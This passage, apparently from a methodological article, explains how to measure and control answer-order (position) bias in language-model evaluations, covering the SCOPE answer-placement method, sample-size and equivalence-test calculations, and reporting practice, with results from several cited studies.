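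Their method, SCOPE, then places the correct answers of a benchmark mostly in the slots the model avoids. If the model chose slot $k$ with probability $p_k$, the correct answer goes there with probability

$$q_k=\frac{1/p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/p_j}.$$

A model that ignores the content and follows only its slot preference would then be right with probability

$$\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_kq_k=\frac{n}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/p_j}\leq\frac{1}{n}.$$

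If a model's preferences for the four slots are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the correct answers go in those slots 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time, and $\ell$ is 19.2%.

If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four slots, a model that guesses scores 25% whichever slots it prefers. This already stops models from scoring through lucky positions, which is the purpose Jeong and colleagues give for SCOPE. SCOPE also penalises bias, so a biased model that guesses scores worse than an unbiased one that guesses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, the paper reports an $\ell$ of 0.4%. This is possible only if the model almost never chose at least one slot in the null prompts, and nearly all the correct answers were then placed in such slots.

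Null prompts can show that a model has a standing preference and which slots it favours, but not how often this preference overrides real differences between options or whether it is the same in another layout. For the search example, lists of identical results work better because they keep the query, the JSON and the answer format.

Removing only the question leaves the content of the options in the prompt. In Ovcharov's experiment, GPT-5.6 found the correct legal statement about half the time without the question. To separate legal knowledge from a slot preference, he ran the answer-moving test and added up the four accuracies, one for each slot the correct answer occupied. For a model that ignores the content, they sum to 100%, however uneven its preference. The sums were 143% for Sonnet 4.6 and 201% for GPT-5.6.

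### The number of queries

The evaluator has to decide in advance how small an effect the test should detect. Suppose a first-slot share of 17.5% would matter, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. With a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the test's power), the number of independent lists is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}+0.84\sqrt{0.175\times0.825}\right)^2}{(0.175-0.125)^2}\approx 375.$$

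Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal quantiles for the significance level and the power. Detecting a share of 15% would take about 1,440 lists. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator chose in advance to test the first slot. Some models favour later slots, and a single chi-squared test of all eight would need about 630 lists to detect the pattern in the original calculation if the other seven slots shared the loss equally.

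The 375 lists must come from different queries. Showing each list in all eight orders produces 3,000 answers per arm, but these are not 3,000 independent observations. If $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same list, where an answer counts as 1 if the model chose the first slot and 0 otherwise, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3000}{1+7\rho}.$$

If the correlation between answers within a list is 0.2, the 3,000 answers carry as much information as 1,250 independent ones, and if it is 1, as much as 375. The correlation can also be negative, because when the model picks the same page in all eight orders, exactly one of those picks is in the first slot. The simplest solution is to calculate one first-slot share per list and treat the 375 shares as the data. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator can repeatedly resample whole lists with replacement and recalculate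 the average each time.

Repeating the same queries cannot replace testing more of them. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but each condition used only six pairs of products. They based their intervals on pairs rather than individual trials, and warned that the intervals may still be too narrow.

Comparing two arms takes more data than comparing one arm with chance. To distinguish shares of 17.5% and 12.5%, each arm needs about 800 independent answers. The 3,000 answers from 375 lists are enough if the correlation between answers to the same list stays below about 0.4, and using the same lists in both arms usually makes the comparison more precise.

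Besides the 375 close lists, the evaluator could include 100 lists of identical products and 100 clear lists. Allouah and colleagues' estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that it would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time, and about 35 lists would be enough to detect an effect that large. Running all 575 lists in eight orders and five arms takes 23,000 requests, and the repeated requests for 100 lists add 3,500.

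### Showing that there is no effect

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that order has no effect, because the test may have been too small. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models a 77-question law school admission test in the original order and in one shuffled order. The accuracy of a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 53.2% to 64.9% after the shuffle, but even this difference was not significant. On 1,037 other questions, the model scored 63.2% and 63.1% in the two orders.

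An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by presuming a meaningful bias until the data rule it out. The evaluator sets a margin, for example 5 percentage points on either side of 12.5%. The first slot then passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its share lies entirely between 7.5% and 17.5%. If the true share is 12.5%, about 375 independent lists give an 80% chance of passing, the same number as before. A margin of 2 points would take about 2,340 lists for the same chance. To claim that no slot has a meaningful advantage, the evaluator has to apply the test to all eight.

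The test also needs a measure that would reveal the bias. Ku used a margin of 2 points for the difference in accuracy between the two orders, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on all parts of the larger test. But if the correct answers are spread over the slots in both orders, a preference for one slot helps on some questions and hurts on others, so accuracy may hardly change. These models also scored between 97% and 99%, which left little room for any effect.

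Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. A small Qwen model in the same study scored 56.7% in the original order and 57.5% after the shuffle, but 308 of its 1,037 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ku attributes these changes to random variation. This is plausible, because when the model received the same questions five times in the same order, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them. Comparing the flip rate after the shuffle with the flip rate between two runs in the original order would show whether the shuffle caused additional changes.

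### Reporting the results

The evaluator should report the share of choices each slot received, the flip rate and its baseline separately for each model, arm and kind of list. Averages over models can mislead. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, the first slot was worth about $12 a night on average, but its advantage for one model was about ten times the group's average.

The evaluation should report each slot's share of choices in percentage points. *CCD-Bench* reports Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, and treats values below 0.10 as negligible. If the first slot in a list of eight gets 17.5% of choices and the other slots split the rest equally, V is only 0.06 in its usual form for a single set of shares, but a page in the first slot is chosen 40% more often than by chance.

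If the model may answer "none of these", the evaluator needs to count those replies separately. Otherwise, a model that often declines to choose would look stable because it makes few choices that could flip. Zarei and colleagues count ties separately for judges that can call two summaries equal. They distinguish cases where the judge's preference reverses with the order from cases where it names a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

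The report should also state the model version, the service, the temperature and the reasoning effort, which changed the position effects that Wadi and Ma measured. Fixing the analysis in advance prevents the evaluator from picking the most striking slot afterwards. Before collecting the main data, Baig and colleagues computed a cryptographic hash of their plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan.

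### Keeping the bias out of another result

Many evaluators only want to know which model answers better or which product description is more persuasive. They don't need the five arms, but they do need to prevent order from favouring one side. The minimum is to:

- draw a new random order for each item;
- log the order together with the answer;
- repeat the run with several sets of random orders and report the spread;
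- keep the real order in the main test if the deployed system has one.

One random order per item is often enough to estimate an average score. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), the correct answers were roughly balanced over the letters, and the score from a single run was very close to the average of four runs that placed the correct answer in each position in turn. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) rotates the correct option through every position, which turns 2,710 questions into 9,010 requests per model. The extra requests are useful when individual answers matter or when small differences between models must be measured reliably.

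An unbalanced answer key can make a model look more capable than it is. In Ovcharov's main test without questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29.0% of the items. The model scored 29.2%, seemingly better than chance, but its letter preferences alone would have produced 28.7%.

A log of the chosen letters helps because accuracy alone can hide a bias. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered 84% of 50 questions correctly but chose D 22 times and A and B 8 times each. Combining the original answer with answers from reordered versions raised accuracy to 92%. The system still chose D 20 times, so the higher accuracy did not mean that the preference had gone.

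Position bias can also produce false findings about other preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* tested whether models prefer their own descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the pairs that included its own product descriptions, and in 26% of the others. Choices made by position split evenly between the two texts, so they pulled the share won by its own descriptions down from 83% to 63%. The model therefore seemed to favour its own text 19.5 points less than other models' text. Among the pairs it decided by content, it favoured its own text 1.9 points more. Both orders were balanced, so the problem was visible only in the logged choices.

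Removing the effect of order doesn't always make the answers better. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models grade texts on a five-point scale and balanced the order in which the prompt listed the grades. Agreement with human graders improved detectably in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mainly for the most biased models, and didn't detectably change in the other 4.

When the order of the options carries information or users will always encounter it, the main score should come from that order. A second run with shuffled options shows how much the score depends on it. For example, if a deployed agent receives results in search order, a test with only random orders doesn't measure how it will perform in use.

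The second run is especially useful when the order reflects the thing under study. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examined whether agents choosing from 48 titles follow earlier agents' recommendations. In one condition, the most recommended titles were also at the top of the list, so an agent could pick them because of the recommendations or because of their position. In a separate condition without recommendations, most of the models showed little position bias. The paper acknowledges that this may not rule out position bias in the first condition, because displaying the recommendation counts could itself make agents favour the top of the list. Showing the counts next to titles in random order would test that directly.
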